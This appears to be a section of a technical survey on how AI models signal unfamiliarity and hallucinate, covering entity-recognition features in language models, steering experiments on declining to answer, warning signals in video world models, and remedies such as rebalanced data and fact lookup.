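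A distance-based detector measures how far an input's embedding is from those of the training examples. If a new photo's embedding is (3, 4) and the nearest training photo's is (0, 0), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a limit of 2, the program flags the photo. The result depends on what the embedding captures. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may have learned little beyond the shape of ears and snouts, so a fox's embedding can fall among those of dogs and go unflagged.

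Another approach is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Training pushes the networks to agree on the examples but constrains them less elsewhere, so disagreement suggests a gap in the data. However, similar networks can all make the same mistake. For example, five ReLU networks that have learned x² from examples up to x = 4, where the value is 16, might continue from there in straight lines with slopes between 6.8 and 7.2. At x = 10, their predictions would all lie between 56.8 and 59.2, although the correct value is 100.

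Rocha and colleagues measured this effect with the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a central point. At distances outside the training range, an ensemble's disagreement was only 9% as large as its error.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that distance and disagreement can rank inputs backwards. In their experiment with sin(x² + y²), the distant test points whose answers they regard as already determined were farther from the training data than the other distant points (1.16 on average, compared with 0.82), and the ensemble disagreed more about them. They count warnings about these points as false alarms. But the ensemble was about equally wrong on both groups, so a warning not to trust it would have been right for both. Such detectors can at best estimate whether a particular model will fail, not whether a better method could work out the answer.

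### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of unfamiliarity inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activity at the last token of each name into separate features.

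In all four categories, one feature was active mostly for known names and another mostly for unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, while the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name one. When the researchers added a large amount of the unknown-name feature, the chat version of the smaller model declined nearly every question. When they added the known-name feature instead, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

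The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Fine-tuning therefore probably used a signal that already existed. The features also seem to affect recall. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in the later layers that normally extract facts about it.

Whether a model will answer correctly is harder to predict from its features. Another feature responds to text about uncertain or undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong with an AUC of only 0.73, where chance is 0.5.

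### How a familiar name switches off caution

Experiments that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025 show in more detail how recognizing a name overrides Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer. One example uses Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model wrote "pickleball" when it had to continue a sentence about the sport he plays, but it apologized and declined to answer when a user asked about his sport in a chat.

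The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features for any question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features when the model was asked about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

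The same mechanism failed when the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

The opposite error happens too. An August 2025 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a prompt that leads Claude to play a preschool child. The role strengthens the response "I don't know", even though the model normally knows the answer.

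Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation of the circuit is incomplete. They usually had to change the features by much more than their natural activity to get a visible effect. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Does the model use the signal?

Large artificial changes to a feature can make a model act through mechanisms it doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the features from Ferrando and colleagues at more natural values. They first confirmed the original result in the smaller Gemma 2 model. Strongly activating the unknown-name feature made the model decline 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%.

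They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it beyond that range raised the share by 12 points. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined, which could also be chance.

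A single feature may be too narrow, so Che and Li also tested the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this broader signal reproduced 89% of the difference in declining, but removing it eliminated only 7%, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. So recognition influences whether these models decline, but researchers have found no single feature that explains most of the decision.

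*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) reports a similar split in the same Gemma model. A simple classifier that read the model's activity perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. But when the researchers added the average difference in activity between the two groups to the model, it invented more answers instead of fewer. Many of the invented names, such as the country Norlandia, sound made up, so the classifier could have relied partly on that. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's activity also distinguished obscure real things from common ones, with an AUC of 0.99.

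### Familiar names and wrong answers

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared several ways of reading such signals in four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. One method was a classifier trained on the model's activity. Another needed no training and simply measured whether the activity was concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. A third, called semantic entropy, sampled five answers and measured how much their meanings varied. The table gives the AUC of each method:

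| Method | Famous or invented athlete? | Right or wrong answer about a famous one? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.99–1.00 | Up to 0.93, but inconsistent |
| Concentration of activity | 0.94–0.98 | No better than a simple baseline |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71–0.83 | Up to 0.87 |

Reading a model's activity before it answers works very well for telling whether it recognizes a name, while comparing its finished answers is more useful for catching errors about familiar people. These tasks differ because a model can recognize a name and still answer incorrectly. The smallest model's activity separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it didn't give five correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous athletes. Even the largest model did so for only 19. The strict grading somewhat understated the models' accuracy because it also failed answers that the length limit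 had cut off.

The models almost never acted on the signal. They gave 2,520 answers, of which 1,680 were about obscure or invented athletes, and declined only twice.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to twelve models from four families. All four families had a signal that separated real from invented names, but only one model, Gemma 4 12B, declined questions without outside intervention. Adding or subtracting a familiarity direction in one layer could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower its rate for unknown names from 73% to 0%. As Che and Li argue, such control doesn't prove that the model relies on this direction in ordinary use.

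A separate program can act on the signal when the model doesn't. It can read the model's activity after the question but before the answer begins, then either decline the question or search for the facts. In Brzezinka's tests, this was competitive with other methods that work before the model answers, but methods that examine the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

### Gaps in a model of the physical world

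A world model is a network that predicts what a camera will show next, given the recent video frames and an action such as moving a joystick. Planning programs use it to try out actions before taking them, so a realistic but false prediction can lead to a bad decision. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that such errors come mainly from gaps in the training data.

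To test this, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a collection of 65,600 recorded runs of 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking, mazes and arcade games. It contains 427 hours of video, with the action and reward at every step, and a working simulator for each task, so researchers can compare a prediction with what happens. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks and kept ten for later tests. Each of the 200 tasks had 260 runs, but a run could last from 25 to 1,000 frames, so the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%.

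The model's encoder compresses each frame into a code, its dynamics network predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the action, and its decoder turns the predicted code back into a picture. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination.

In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder change the scene before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from its training data.

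The model can also ignore the player's actions, so that its video looks plausible but unfolds in much the same way whatever the player does. To detect this, the researchers swap actions between examples and count the actions as ignored if the swap raises the prediction error by less than 10%.

In scene divergence, the predicted video drifts into physically impossible events. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

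### Three warning signals and what they measure

Hansen and Wang derived three warning signals from the model itself. The round-trip residual is

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖,

where ẑ is the predicted code. The program decodes the prediction into a picture, encodes that picture again and measures how far the new code is from the original. A picture unlike those the encoder has learned tends to come back with a different code.

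Flow instability measures how much the estimate of the finished frame changes during the later denoising steps, much like the variance used to detect bad pictures from image generators. Inter-seed variance measures how much the predicted frame varies with the starting random noise when the past and the action stay the same. All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, so the researchers divide them by the usual amount of motion in the scene.

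They measured the quality of a prediction by how much it improved on simply repeating the last frame. Across about 9,000 new clips from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with error, so stronger warnings generally meant worse predictions. They also tested how well each signal identified tasks with two of the three kinds of hallucination, again using AUC:

| Signal | Action ignored | Scene diverged |
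|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The amount of motion alone identified scene divergence about as well as the new signals did. This may be because a scene counts as diverged if the model does no better than a repeated frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing by motion also makes the signals larger in still scenes. So part of their success, including the correlation of 0.80, may reflect stillness rather than unfamiliarity. The signals have a clearer advantage over motion in detecting ignored actions.

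The two most direct measures of coverage, distance and the number of frames, did worst overall. This result makes the evidence from detection weaker than the paper's title suggests, but it doesn't refute the coverage explanation, because a task can have many frames that all show the same situation. The experiments that changed the training data are a better test.

### Changing the data

Ordinary training draws frames at random, so tasks with long runs dominate. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally likely. All three warning signals fell, and the predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared error. When the dynamics network got the same amount of extra training with the old sampling, the improvement was only 0.42 decibels, so the new sampling contributed to the gain beyond the effect of extra training.

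The ten new tasks were much harder. Before any predictions, the encoder and decoder already reproduced their frames with more than a hundred times the squared error of familiar ones. The researchers then collected 50 runs of each task in several ways and fine-tuned the model on each set. In one method, which they call curiosity, a program imagined several courses of action and carried out the one with the largest round-trip residual. The score measures how well a planner performed with the resulting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

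| Source of the new runs | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No new runs | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Skilled programs | 0.362 |
| Human players | 0.362 |
| All five sources | 0.390 |

Runs with random actions made the predicted videos far more accurate but lowered the planner's score, probably because they showed few of the situations that matter for completing a task. Curiosity-driven runs did better without needing a skilled player, although the small differences in the table aren't reliable, since the planner had only three attempts at each task. On ten familiar tasks, the combination of all five sources scored slightly lower than runs without any action. Hansen and Wang point out that they tested one fairly small model in simulators, so the method may not work as well for larger models or real robots.

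### Which remedy suits which gap

Most developers don't have a simulator that can produce whatever example is missing. They can collect real examples, generate artificial ones, or have the model look facts up when a user asks. These remedies help with different kinds of difficult input:

| Input | Targeted data | Synthetic data | Looking facts up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Yes | Yes, if the examples are correct | Yes, for facts |
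| Ambiguous | Only with a new kind of measurement | No | Only if a record settles the matter |
| New combination | Partly | Yes, if a program can compute the answers | Supplies the parts, not how they combine |
| No meaning | Can teach the model to decline | The same, at little cost | An empty search is a warning |

Targeted collection requires knowing where the gaps are. Warning signals can help find them, but acting on these signals is easy only where mistakes are harmless. A company that tests cars on public roads can't have people push bicycles into traffic to fill a gap, so it has to stage such scenes on a closed track or simulate them.

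Synthetic data is most useful when something other than the model supplies the right answer. Hansen and Wang took runs by skilled programs and reversed, repeated or dropped some of the actions. Simulators then computed what happened next, so the outcomes were correct by each simulator's rules. A model's own unchecked output may be wrong, and errors multiplied when Aithal and colleagues trained image generators on pictures from earlier ones.

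A program can easily generate any number of meaningless inputs, such as noise pictures or invented names, and pair them with "I don't know". Jung and Gonen's results suggest that a model trained on these pairs may also decline questions about rare real names.

Looking facts up works well for arbitrary facts, such as medical codes. SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, gives each clinical concept a numeric code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that Claude models often made up codes that looked real or gave real ones that were out of date, and that models from other developers also invented codes. This happened even when the researchers marked which words needed a code, so the difficulty wasn't just in finding the medical terms. Checking each code against the current list would catch invented and outdated codes, but not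 a valid code for the wrong condition. The paper's own specialized system produced no hallucinated codes but still chose the wrong code about 12% of the time.

Some errors can be corrected without giving the model new information. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that go away when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur in every wording. If rephrasing helps, the model probably had the fact already. Che and Li asked Gemma about the same things under common and rare names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. But one correct answer among many wordings is weak evidence that the model knows the fact, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

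A model also has to use the information it finds. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested usually ignored a passage that contradicted a common fact, but newer models used the scientists' profiles well.

Deciding when to search is harder. A program that looks up only unfamiliar names would not search for Karpathy's papers, because the model recognizes his name. It is safer to look up arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, references and medical codes, even when the name is familiar.
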